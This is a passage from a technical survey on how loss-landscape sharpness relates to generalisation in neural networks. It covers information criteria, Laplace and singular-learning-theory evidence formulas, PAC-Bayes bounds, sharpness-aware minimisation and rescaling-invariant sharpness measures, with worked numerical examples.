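*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) applies the same formula to models that depend on the input through a single direction, including phase retrieval, which recovers a vector from measurements without their signs. The predictions cover saddles as well as minima. In simulations of gradient descent at finite size, the predicted Hessian spectra agreed very well with the measured ones, and the predicted thresholds agreed qualitatively. The general theorem of Asgari and colleagues assumes Gaussian inputs and a fixed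 number of hidden units as n and d grow, so it does not yet cover wide or deep networks.

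## Large-sample and Bayesian formulas for the gap

A finite sample gives the training loss a slope g at the population minimum. With one parameter and curvature η, this slope moves the training minimum to a point where the population loss is higher by g²/(2η). In classical statistics, averaging this increase over all samples of size n gives a formula for the expected generalisation gap when the number of parameters p is fixed and n is large.

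### Curvature and gradient noise

Let θ* minimise the population loss L, and let θ̂ minimise the empirical loss L_n. With p fixed and n large, the sample and population Hessians nearly agree, so H can stand for either. Let C be the covariance of the gradient of ℓ at θ* on one random example. The sample gradient g = ∇L_n(θ*) is an average of n such gradients, so it has covariance C/n. Its mean is zero because θ* minimises L.

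Near θ*, both losses are approximately quadratic with Hessian H, but only L_n has a slope:

L_n(θ* + δ) ≈ L_n(θ*) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The right-hand side is smallest at δ = −H⁻¹g. The gap L(θ̂) − L_n(θ̂) is then the sum of three parts:

- L(θ̂) − L(θ*), the rise in population loss because training ended in the wrong place, which is about ½ gᵀH⁻¹g.
- L_n(θ*) − L_n(θ̂), the fall in training loss from fitting the sample. This is also about ½ gᵀH⁻¹g.
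- L(θ*) − L_n(θ*), the luck of the draw at a fixed parameter setting, which averages to zero.

The mean of gᵀH⁻¹g is tr(H⁻¹C)/n, so

E[L(θ̂) − L_n(θ̂)] ≈ tr(H⁻¹C)/n.

The training loss plus this correction is Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC), which dates from 1976. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) derive it from the same three parts in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime*. The correction is only an average, and on a single sample the third part is typically of order 1/√n, which exceeds the correction when n is large. TIC is therefore better suited to comparing models on the same data, because they share much of this random variation.

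A one-parameter example shows that a flatter loss can have a smaller or larger gap, depending on what we hold fixed. Let ℓ = (k/2)(w − z)², where z is random with variance σ². The curvature is k, and the gradient at the best w, which is the mean of z, has variance k²σ². The formula gives a gap of k²σ²/(kn) = kσ²/n, which is exact for this loss at every n. With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the gap is 0.04 at k = 4 and 0.01 at k = 1, so the flatter loss has the smaller gap. If we instead fix the gradient variance k²σ² at 1, the gap becomes 1/(kn), and the flatter loss has the larger gap, as it did earlier with a fixed slope.

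So the gap depends on the ratio of gradient noise to curvature. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, give a version with many parameters and k = 1, in which the Hessian is the identity matrix whatever the data and C is the covariance matrix of the data. The Hessian then contains no information about the noise, and they conclude that any estimate of the gap from curvature alone must sometimes fail.

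### When curvature cancels

Suppose that the loss is a negative log-likelihood, ℓ = −log q(y | x; θ), and that the model is correct, so the targets really do follow q at θ*. The probabilities q(y | x; θ) sum to 1 for every θ, so the second derivatives of the sum are zero. Since

∇²q = q (∇² log q + ∇log q ∇log qᵀ),

summing over y shows that the average of −∇² log q equals the average of ∇log q ∇log qᵀ. The first average is H and the second is C. Hence H⁻¹C is the identity matrix, its trace is p, and the expected gap is p/n. This is Akaike's criterion.

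The gap no longer depends on curvature. In the one-parameter example, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with variance 1/k, up to a constant. If that model is correct, σ² = 1/k and the gap is 1/n for every k. A flatter loss makes the estimate of w less accurate, but a given error in w also raises the loss by less, and the two effects cancel.

In the toy model f(x) = abx + c, we should count the product ab as one parameter. H and C are then both the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and the formula gives 2/n. At n = 2 this equals 1, which matches the gap we found at the interpolating minimum. Counting a and b separately would give 1.5.

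For large networks, the raw parameter count is useless for estimating the gap. With 28 million parameters and 50,000 examples, p/n is 560, but a classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3.

### Tests on neural networks

Thomas and colleagues shrank images to 7 × 7 grey pixels to compute H and C exactly for small networks. They trained five architectures on three image collections, with 5,000 to 50,000 training examples. Most eigenvalues of H were close to zero, so they inverted H only on the directions with sizeable eigenvalues. TIC estimated the gap very well, and the trace of the Hessian correlated with it much less. They also tested networks on 2,000 house-number images, varying the width of the network and the fraction of random labels. TIC tracked the gap more closely than Akaike's p/n did in this test.

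These results support the formula as an explanation of the gap, but they do not show that it can predict the gap from training data. Thomas and colleagues computed H and C on test data, which anyone could use to measure the gap directly. The toy model shows why training data may not be enough. At (2, 1, 1) every residual is zero, so the gradient on each training example is also zero. The training-set estimate of C is therefore zero, and the predicted gap is zero instead of 1.

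Naganuma and colleagues tested TIC on more than 5,000 networks, including an image classifier with 134 million parameters. For the large networks, they used versions that need less computation, such as tr(C)/tr(F), where F is the Fisher matrix, the loss's expected Hessian when labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. They estimated these quantities from validation data and used Kendall's τ to compare the resulting ranking of networks with the ranking by measured gap. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

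In the ten settings with more parameters than examples, τ for this ratio was between 0.47 and 0.88. In the five settings with far fewer parameters than examples, it ranged from −0.44 to 0.80, and it was negative for all three networks with nonlinear units. Using the full matrix F⁻¹C did not fix the worst case, a three-layer network with τ of −0.43. The individual traces of H, F and C did not correlate with the gap in the larger settings.

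This pattern is surprising because the derivation assumes that n is much larger than p. Naganuma and colleagues attribute it to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the parameters of a very wide network barely change during training and the network behaves like a linear model. They argue that F is then invertible because it has the same eigenvalues as the kernel, which is built from inner products of the output gradients gᵢ. But the two matrices share only their nonzero eigenvalues. With one output, F on the training set still has at least p − n zero eigenvalues, so the theory does not yet explain the observed correlations.

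Another weakness of the trace ratio is that, with few classes, it does not reflect how well the network separates the class averages. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) points out that there are then few outlying eigenvalues, so the bulk dominates both traces. Information criteria also do not always do well in broader comparisons. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), they were more useful on corrupted test images than their results on ordinary ones suggested, while many sharpness measures correlated positively with the gap on both kinds of image.

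### Describing a minimum in bits

The original argument for flat minima was based on description length rather than sampling noise. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) explains the minimum description length principle, under which the best model minimises the total number of bits needed to describe its weights and its errors on the data. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber) applied this principle to the precision of the weights.

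Suppose a weight lies between 0 and 1. If we can tolerate an error of up to 1/16, we can divide the interval into 8 cells and specify one with 3 bits. If the error must stay below 1/1,024, we need 512 cells and 9 bits. With curvature k, the loss rises by ½kΔ² at distance Δ, so for a fixed rise in loss the tolerable error is proportional to 1/√k. Each fourfold increase in curvature halves that error and adds one bit. Summed over the eigenvectors of H, the number of bits is ½ log₂ det H plus a constant.

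Few models have short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit the data by luck. PAC-Bayes bounds turn similar reasoning into guarantees.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained networks to minimise the training error plus a multiple of the estimated bits. In one experiment with 200 noisy points, the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Across ten runs, the error rate was 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit with ordinary training and 0.00 to 0.25 points above it with their method. Their method also switched off all but one hidden unit, so the gain may come from a smaller network as much as from a flatter minimum.

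The journal version, *Flat Minima* (1997), presents not needing a good prior over the weights as an advantage of the argument. But dividing each weight's range into equal cells amounts to choosing a uniform prior. If we rescale the weights and keep the cells the same size, the number of bits changes even though the function stays the same.

### The Laplace approximation

The Bayesian evidence is the probability that a model assigns to the training data, averaged over a prior φ(θ). For a negative log-likelihood loss, it is

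Z_n = ∫ exp(−nL_n(θ)) φ(θ) dθ.

When n is large, almost all of the integral comes from near the minima. Around one minimum θ̂, we can replace L_n by its quadratic approximation and φ by its value there. What remains is a Gaussian integral, equal to (2π/n)^(p/2) / √det H. Taking minus the logarithm gives

−log Z_n ≈ nL_n(θ̂) + (p/2) log n + ½ log det H − log φ(θ̂) − (p/2) log 2π.

A lower value is better. The curvature term is the description length again, in nats instead of bits. Unlike the first term, it does not grow with n.

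If two minima of a ten-parameter model have the same prior density, and every Hessian eigenvalue at one is four times the corresponding eigenvalue at the other, the flatter minimum has an advantage of ½ × 10 × log 4, or about 6.9, in log evidence. To make up for this, the sharper minimum needs a training loss 0.069 lower at n = 100 but only 0.00069 lower at n = 10,000, so flatness matters more relative to training loss when data are scarce.

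The evidence Z_n is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each example given the earlier ones, so −log Z_n is the total loss from predicting all n examples in sequence. The loss on the next example is only the increase in −log Z_n from n to n + 1. The curvature term contributes almost nothing to this increase, while (p/2) log n contributes about p/(2n). So for a correct model, curvature affects the total loss but not, to leading order, the error that remains after n examples. This agrees with Akaike's result, in which p/(2n) is the rise in population loss and another p/(2n) is the fall in training loss.

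### Singular Hessians

Both formulas fail if H has a zero eigenvalue, because TIC requires H⁻¹, which does not exist, and the Laplace formula includes ½ log det H, which is minus infinity. Tiny eigenvalues are almost as bad. A thousand eigenvalues of 10⁻⁶ contribute about −6,900 to the Laplace formula. At n = 10,000, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 10 in each of these directions, far beyond the region where a network's loss is likely to be quadratic.

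Some zero eigenvalues are harmless. In the toy model, we can remove the zero eigenvalue by using ab as the parameter. In other cases no such change of parameters exists.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* distinguishes regular models from singular ones. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is always positive definite. All other models, including neural networks, are singular. Watanabe showed that the evidence of a singular model still has a simple expansion, with the learning coefficient λ in place of p/2. This λ is unrelated to the eigenvalues λₖ.

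To define it, let V(t) be the volume of parameters near a minimum whose population loss is within t of the minimum. As Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain, for small t

V(t) ≈ c t^λ,

sometimes with an extra power of log(1/t). For a regular model, the region is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to t^(p/2)/√det H. So λ is p/2, and the curvature affects only c.

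The evidence follows from the volume. If we use the population loss in place of the sample loss and assume a flat prior, the integral near the minimum is proportional to

∫ e^(−nt) dV(t) = cλ ∫ e^(−nt) t^(λ−1) dt = c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ),

where Γ is the gamma function. Its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant, so −log Z_n is about nL_n + λ log n. From n to n + 1 the second term grows by about λ/n. If the model can represent the true distribution, this is the expected excess loss of the Bayesian prediction, which averages over the posterior instead of using a single θ̂.

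### Flat directions of different orders

The one-parameter loss w² is within t of its minimum when |w| ≤ t^(1/2), which gives a volume of 2t^(1/2) and λ = ½. For w⁴, the volume is 2t^(1/4) and λ = ¼.

| Population loss | Second derivative at 0 | Volume at t = 10⁻⁸ | λ | λ/n at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100w² | 200 | 0.00002 | ½ | 0.0005 |
| w² | 2 | 0.0002 | ½ | 0.0005 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.02 | ¼ | 0.00025 |
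| constant | 0 | the whole interval | 0 | 0 |

λ distinguishes w⁴ from a constant loss, although the two have the same Hessian at the minimum. It is the same for w² and 100w², whose curvatures differ by a factor of 100. In a large sample, the error therefore depends on how many directions are flat and how flat they are, and hardly at all on how sharp the others are. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve the tolerance t. They prove that a smooth invertible change of parameters does not alter λ.

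The expansion also gives the sample size at which the posterior shifts from one minimum to another. Suppose one minimum has a loss 0.01 higher than the other but a learning coefficient 5 lower. Ignoring the constants, the minimum with the higher loss has more posterior weight while 0.01n is less than 5 log n, which is up to about 4,200 examples. Beyond that, the minimum with the lower loss dominates. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that one approach to studying how networks develop during training builds on this expansion.

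Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists deep linear networks and some three-layer ones, and proves upper bounds for others. Elsewhere researchers must estimate λ. Lau and colleagues sample parameters θ near the trained ones with density proportional to

exp(−(n/log n) L_n(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²),

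where γ keeps the samples close to θ̂. They then multiply the average rise in training loss by n/log n. In a quadratic basin, a Gaussian integral shows that a direction with curvature λₖ contributes

½ λₖ / (λₖ + γ log n / n).

A strongly curved direction correctly contributes ½. But with γ = 100 and n = 50,000, any direction with curvature well below 0.02 counts as nearly flat, even if it is exactly quadratic. So in practice the estimate is an effective count of directions at a chosen scale.

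For deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates of λ agreed well with the theoretical values. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most training losses had fallen to nearly zero. These settings affect much else besides λ, so the experiment does not show that a lower λ caused the improvement. The theory applies better to Bayesian prediction than to ordinary training, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume itself instead of its exponent.

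### A soft rank of the Hessian

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, arrive at a similar count from TIC. They consider training with weight decay, which adds (α/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, and measure flatness by

rank_α(H) = tr(H(H + αI)⁻¹) = Σ λₖ/(λₖ + α).

Each eigenvalue far above α adds about 1 to the soft rank, and each one far below α adds almost 0. In the toy model with α = 0.01, the soft rank is 1.988 at (2, 1, 1) and 1.989 at (4, ½, 1), although the top eigenvalue more than triples. Dividing by n = 2 gives about 0.99, close to the true gap of 1.

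The link to the gap requires three assumptions:

- The loss is the negative log-likelihood of an exponential family, which includes squared loss and cross-entropy.
- The model is calibrated at the population minimum. Among inputs that receive the same output, the labels occur with the predicted probabilities.
- The model's errors and its uncertainty are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs.

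Under these assumptions C, F and H are equal before weight decay. Weight decay changes the Hessian to H + αI, so tr(H⁻¹C) becomes the soft rank. Shoham and colleagues prove that n times the expected gap converges to the soft rank, up to an error of order α.

For uncalibrated models, they multiply the soft rank by tr(C)/tr(F), which is roughly the ratio of the squared prediction error to the model's own uncertainty. Thomas and colleagues had used this ratio alone, which severely underestimates the gap. The ratio is also very hard to estimate from training data, so only the soft rank can be computed from the training set. If a classifier gives every correct training label a probability of at least 1 − ε, the ratio on the training set is at most 2ε, but on new data it can be very large because the classifier makes some mistakes with high confidence.

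Shoham and colleagues tested this on three small architectures and three image collections, again with 7 × 7 grey images. They varied the weight decay, batch size, learning rate and training set size (from 5,000 to 20,000 examples). They computed each measure from F on the training data and compared it with the gap.

| Measure | Kendall's τ with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| ½ log det(F/α + I) | 0.82 |
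| Trace | 0.28 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The second measure is the curvature term of the Laplace approximation with a Gaussian prior. The prior keeps the term finite when F has zero eigenvalues. This measure did almost as well as the soft rank, while the two usual measures of sharpness did poorly.

However, the comparison favours the first two measures because both contain the weight decay α, which affects the gap directly and took seven values spanning a factor of ten million. Some of the correlation may therefore come from α rather than from curvature, and only a comparison among networks trained with the same α could separate the two. The soft rank also became less reliable as overfitting increased, so it works least well for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

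## Generalisation bounds that contain sharpness

The large-sample formulas estimate the average gap and become accurate only as n grows. PAC-Bayes bounds hold at every n, with a stated probability, and assume little about the data. But they are usually loose, and they bound the loss of a network with random noise added to its parameters.

### A guarantee for noisy parameters

Before seeing the data, we choose a probability distribution P over the parameters, called the prior. After training, we choose a second distribution Q, called the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way and need not come from Bayes' rule. Below, Q will be a Gaussian centred at the trained parameters. We write L_n(Q) and L(Q) for the average training loss and average population loss of parameters drawn from Q.

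The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(q/p) over parameters drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero when the two distributions agree. If P gives equal probability to 1,000 models and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If Q spreads its probability evenly over 100 of them, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. Flatness enters the bound because a minimum surrounded by many models that fit equally well allows a smaller KL divergence.

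Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, use a square-root form of the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L_n(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))].

Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, start from a linear form instead. We fix a number β between 0 and 1 in advance, and then every Q satisfies

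L(Q) ≤ L_n(Q)/β + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / (2β(1 − β)n).

Both forms hold for all Q at once, so we may centre Q on whatever parameters training happens to find.

### Sharpness against distance

Let Q add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each of the trained parameters θ. Let P have the same variance but a centre w₀ fixed in advance, such as zero or the random initialisation, and let R be the distance from w₀ to θ. At the point θ + u, the logarithm of the density ratio is

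(‖θ + u − w₀‖² − ‖u‖²)/(2σ²) = (R² + 2u·(θ − w₀))/(2σ²).

The noise u averages to zero, so KL(Q‖P) = R²/(2σ²). The noise also raises the training loss by about (σ²/2) trace(H), as in the formula for the average rise. With β = ½ and an interpolating minimum, the linear bound is therefore 2 log(1/δ)/n plus twice the sum

(σ²/2) trace(H) + R²/(2σ²n).

The first term is a sharpness penalty and the second is a complexity penalty. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, derive the same two terms, with w₀ = 0, for image classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs.

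More noise raises the first cost and lowers the second. Take n = 50,000, R² = 100 and a trace of 10:

| σ | Sharpness cost | Complexity cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.004 | 1.25 |

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = R/√(n trace(H)). The two costs are then equal, and their sum is

R √(trace(H)/n).

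With a trace of 10, the sum is 0.14. With a trace of 1,000, it is 1.4, and a bound this large is called vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. We would need 5 million examples to bring the sum back to 0.14 at the higher trace. The parameter count p does not appear in the formula, although both the trace and R can grow with p.

Strictly, σ cannot depend on the measured trace, because the prior must be fixed before training. The usual remedy is to prove the bound for each σ in a grid and divide δ among these values, which adds a small logarithmic term to the bound.

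The square-root form gives a slower rate. Without the logarithm, and with n in place of n − 1, its two costs are (σ²/2) trace(H) and R/(2σ√n). The best noise level satisfies σ³ = R/(2√n trace(H)), and the sum is then about

0.94 (R² trace(H)/n)^(1/3).

Halving this sum takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for the linear form. At n = 50,000 and a trace of 10, the sum is 0.26, slightly smaller than the linear bound, which is 0.28 including the factor of 2. With R and the trace held fixed, the linear bound is smaller from about 90,000 examples. But it also contains twice the training loss, so its faster rate is useful mainly for models that fit the sample almost perfectly.

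### Computed bounds for a digit classifier

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, showed that a bound of this kind can fall below 1 for a network with far more parameters than examples. They trained networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9, then gave each weight its own noise variance and used gradient descent on the weights and variances to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was centred on the random initialisation.

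| Network | Parameters | KL divergence | Test error with noise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

The second network has five times as many parameters as the first, but its KL divergence is only 66% larger. With random labels, the divergence is 39 times larger, because the optimiser could not find a broad region of low training error near the initialisation. So the bound, unlike the parameter count, distinguishes networks that learned something from one that memorised random labels.

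The final figures for true labels come from a tighter form of the theorem, which limits the KL divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are the training error and the population error. For the first network, the limit is about 0.094 and the noisy training error is 0.028. This gives a bound of 0.161 on the population error, compared with 0.245 from the square-root form.

The best of these bounds is almost five times the measured test error. Dziugaite and Roy conclude that the trained weights lie in a fairly large region of low training error, which supports the flat-minima hypothesis for this task. They did not show that gradient descent finds such regions in general.

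### The bound behind sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues motivate SAM, which trains a network to have low loss throughout a neighbourhood, with a PAC-Bayes bound on the worst-case rise. They assume that Gaussian noise does not lower the population loss at θ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, L(θ) is at most the largest value of L_n within distance ρ of θ, plus

√[(p log(1 + (‖θ‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(log n/p))²) + 4 log(n/δ) + 8 log(6n + 3p)) / (n − 1)].

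The factor p comes from two steps of the proof. The prior is centred at zero, and its variance may differ from σ². The best choice, σ² + ‖θ‖²/p, gives a KL divergence of

(p/2) log(1 + ‖θ‖²/(pσ²)).

Since log(1 + x) is at most x, this never exceeds ‖θ‖²/(2σ²), the term we had before, so a large p does not yet make the bound worse.

The bound becomes much looser when the proof replaces the average over noise with the maximum over a ball of radius ρ. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√p, so it stays inside the ball only if σ is at most about ρ/√p. With 28 million parameters and ρ = 0.05, the default that Foret and colleagues recommend, that limit is about 0.00001. Noise this small makes the KL divergence very large. If ‖θ‖ = 10 and n = 50,000, the square root is at least 38. For this p, n and ρ, the bound is vacuous whenever ‖θ‖ exceeds 0.004.

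Replacing the average rise with the worst-case rise can only loosen the bound, because a maximum is never below an average. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the worst-case rise as a measure of sharpness. Foret and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation, and their training method replaces the square root with an ordinary penalty on ‖θ‖², so SAM has to be judged by its measured benefits.

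### From the noisy model to the trained one

People usually deploy the trained network without noise. The gap of that network equals the gap of the noisy one plus a correction,

[L_n(Q) − L_n(θ)] − [L(Q) − L(θ)],

which is the rise in training loss caused by the noise minus the rise in population loss. To second order it is σ²/2 times the difference between the sample and population traces. The assumption made by Foret and colleagues amounts to ignoring the second bracket, which is safe if it is not negative.

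Zhang and colleagues keep it. In their bound the two rises nearly cancel, and only a fraction (1 − β)/β of the sharpness cost remains. They can therefore take β close to 1, which avoids doubling the training loss. For a loss between 0 and C, they prove that

L(θ) ≤ (1 + ε) L_n(θ) + (1 + ε) √(Cαr²/n) + a remainder of order n^(−3/4).

Here r is the largest distance that fine-tuning may move the parameters from a pretrained model, and α is the largest Hessian trace for any single example and any parameters within that distance. The bound requires the Hessian to change smoothly with the parameters.

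The remainder contains a term of order σ²√(p/n), which the final statement absorbs by treating p as fixed. With p = 28 million parameters and n = 50,000 examples, √(p/n) is about 24, so the remainder may not be small. Taking β closer to 1 also requires a larger σ, which makes the quadratic approximation less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as non-vacuous based on measured traces. After ordinary fine-tuning of ResNet-34, an image classifier, the trace was 4,128 on CIFAR-10 (45,000 training images) and 28,607 on a set of 1,396 retina scans. For the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on two question-answering datasets with several training methods, traces ranged from 193 to 372. If we substitute the measured trace for α and set C = 1, the main term is 0.30r for CIFAR-10 and 4.5r for the retina scans. It is below 1 only if r is less than 3.3 for CIFAR-10 and less than 0.22 for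 the retina scans. The true α is at least as large as the measured trace, because α is a maximum over examples and models, while the measured trace is an average over the training set for one model.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, bound the correction directly for smooth losses, including unbounded ones. This adds to the bound a multiple of Rσ/√n times a measure of how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in the parameters, plus a smaller term, where R is the radius of a ball that must contain θ. Both terms vanish as n grows, whereas some earlier methods for removing the noise leave an error that does not depend on n. Sharpness therefore still matters for the noiseless network, but now through the first and second derivatives of its outputs.

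### Rescaling and the choice of noise

Rescaling the weights changes the bound as well as the sharpness. On the toy model's curve of minima, where ab = 2 and c = 1, trace(H) is a² + b² + 1. If the prior is centred at zero, R² has the same value, so R√trace(H) is also a² + b² + 1, which is 6 at (2, 1, 1) and 17.25 at (4, ½, 1).

In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer by 10 and divide the next by 10. This multiplies the first layer's squared norm by 100 and divides the trace of its part of the Hessian by 100. The reverse happens in the next layer. Dinh and colleagues used such rescalings in 2017 to make minima arbitrarily sharp. The product of each layer's squared norm and trace stays the same, but the bound combines the total norm with the total trace, and both totals change.

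The repair by Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, is to let the noise differ between weight matrices. Suppose matrix W_l receives noise of variance σ_l², and let T_l be the trace of its part of the Hessian. The costs become

Σ [(σ_l²/2) T_l + ‖W_l‖²/(2σ_l²n)],

where ‖W_l‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Minimising each term separately gives

(1/√n) Σ ‖W_l‖ √T_l.

Rescaling whole layers leaves every product in this sum unchanged. If we treat each of the three toy weights as a matrix, the products are 2, 2 and 1, so the sum is 5 everywhere on the curve of minima. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most R√trace(H) with the same prior centre. In the toy model, the sum equals R√trace(H) at a = b = √2, where the weights are balanced.

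The prior has to allow for every noise variance we might choose. Tsuzuku and colleagues give equal prior probability to each positive floating-point number, of which a 32-bit format has about 2³¹, so each chosen variance adds about 21.5 to the KL divergence. With n = 50,000, choosing one variance for each of 16 matrices adds 0.007 to KL/n. Choosing one for each of 28 million weights would add 12,000, and the bound would again depend mainly on the number of parameters.

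One variance per matrix is still not enough, because we can also rescale a single hidden unit by dividing its incoming weights by α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore give each row and each column of a matrix its own factor, and set the noise for a weight by multiplying its row and column factors. They call the minimum over these factors normalised sharpness. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns then needs 2,000 factors instead of a million. Each factor adds 21.5 to the KL term, so together they still add 0.86 to KL/n when n = 50,000, and a useful numerical bound would need a coarser grid.

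For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with varying fractions of random labels, normalised sharpness had a correlation of 0.91 with the accuracy gap, compared with 0.71 for the trace. Some of the improvement may come from a difference in the loss, because normalised sharpness was computed with a cross-entropy that first standardises the network's outputs, and the trace with the ordinary cross-entropy.

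The invariance depends on centring the prior at zero. If we centre it on an initialisation of (1, 1, 0) in the toy model, the sum is 2 at (2, 1, 1) and 4.5 at (4, ½, 1). Both are below 5, so the bound is tighter, but it again depends on the scaling. Dziugaite and Roy considered centring the prior on the initialisation important for their results, but Tsuzuku and colleagues saw no benefit from it in deep networks.

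*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) fits the noise to the whole Hessian H by taking Q uniform on the ellipsoid δᵀHδ ≤ ρ². The average rise in training loss is close to ρ²/2 whatever the curvature, and H affects only the ellipsoid's volume, through det H. The final bound replaces the determinant with the Rényi entropy of the Hessian, which is large when the eigenvalues are spread evenly. This construction works only if every eigenvalue is positive. At an interpolating minimum with more parameters than examples, the ellipsoid is infinitely long in the flat directions, so the support of a prior on a finite ball cannot contain it.

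### When distance outweighs sharpness

The three interpolating solutions of the regression with 4,000 parameters and 1,000 examples have the same Hessian, so only the distance term R differs between them. The squared loss is unbounded, so the theorem above does not strictly apply, but we can still compute R√(trace(H)/n) with the prior centred at zero. The trace is about 4,000, which gives about 2R.

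| Solution | R | 2R | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shortest interpolating vector | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Shortest vector plus a perpendicular vector of length 10 | 10 | 20 | 50.4 |

The distance term correctly ranks the third solution last, but it also ranks the shortest vector ahead of the true parameters. The bound guarantees a small loss only when it is itself small, so a sharp or distant minimum may still generalise well.

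Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested sharpness and complexity together on trained image classifiers, using the norm of the parameters to measure complexity. They looked at pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network still had the larger generalisation gap. For a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness by the Hessian trace. It happened in only 3.4% when they measured sharpness by the average rise in training loss after adding noise to each weight with a standard deviation of half that weight's size.

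This fits the theory, because the PAC-Bayes bound contains the average rise at a finite σ, which the trace approximates only when the noise is small. But for a wide residual network without batch normalisation, the ordering still failed in 40% of pairs with the larger noise. When Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, it failed in about 30% of pairs. Replacing the parameter norm with a norm of the network's outputs reduced the pooled failure rate to 2.1%, so the complexity term caused many of the failures.

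### Transformers and language models

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, apply the trade-off to small transformers that learn functions of bit strings. Each function is a weighted sum of ω parities, each over D bits. They construct by hand a transformer that computes the function, and prove that its Hessian trace is at most of order ωD³. They then assume that the trained transformer fits its sample exactly and has no larger norm or sharpness than the hand-built one. In their experiments, the trained transformer's norm and sharpness were both smaller than the hand-built one's by a factor of about 100.

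For ten parities of two bits each, on strings of 20 bits, the bound is non-vacuous with 8,192 training examples. This figure uses a measured value for one term, the change in the Hessian under noise, taken from the hand-built network. With a proved bound on that term instead, the requirement rises to about 2 billion examples, although only about a million different 20-bit strings exist. The result applies to the noisy transformer, and only if training finds a solution as flat as the hand-built one.

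Several recent numerical bounds for full language models use quantities other than sharpness. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the failure of most earlier attempts to the number of parameters, and bounds the error of a chosen prompt instead of that of trained weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that many non-vacuous bounds cover only noisy or compressed networks. One such bound applies to LLaMA2 with its weights rounded to 2 bits and may not hold for the original model.

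*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the sparse features that a model uses. With 200,000 calibration samples, it bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small at 14.84 bits, slightly below the 15.62 bits of uniform guessing. The measured loss was 7.37 bits. With 32,000 samples, the bound rises to a vacuous 20.11 bits. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits with 200,000 samples, compared with 17.97 bits for uniform guessing, and it stays below the guessing loss even with 32,000 samples.

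## Constructed counterexamples and rescaling-proof measures

PAC-Bayes bounds are usually loose, so several researchers have instead studied what sharpness can guarantee by constructing models whose sharpness and population loss we can calculate exactly. The best-known construction, from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), only requires rescaling the weights.

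### Sharpening a minimum by rescaling

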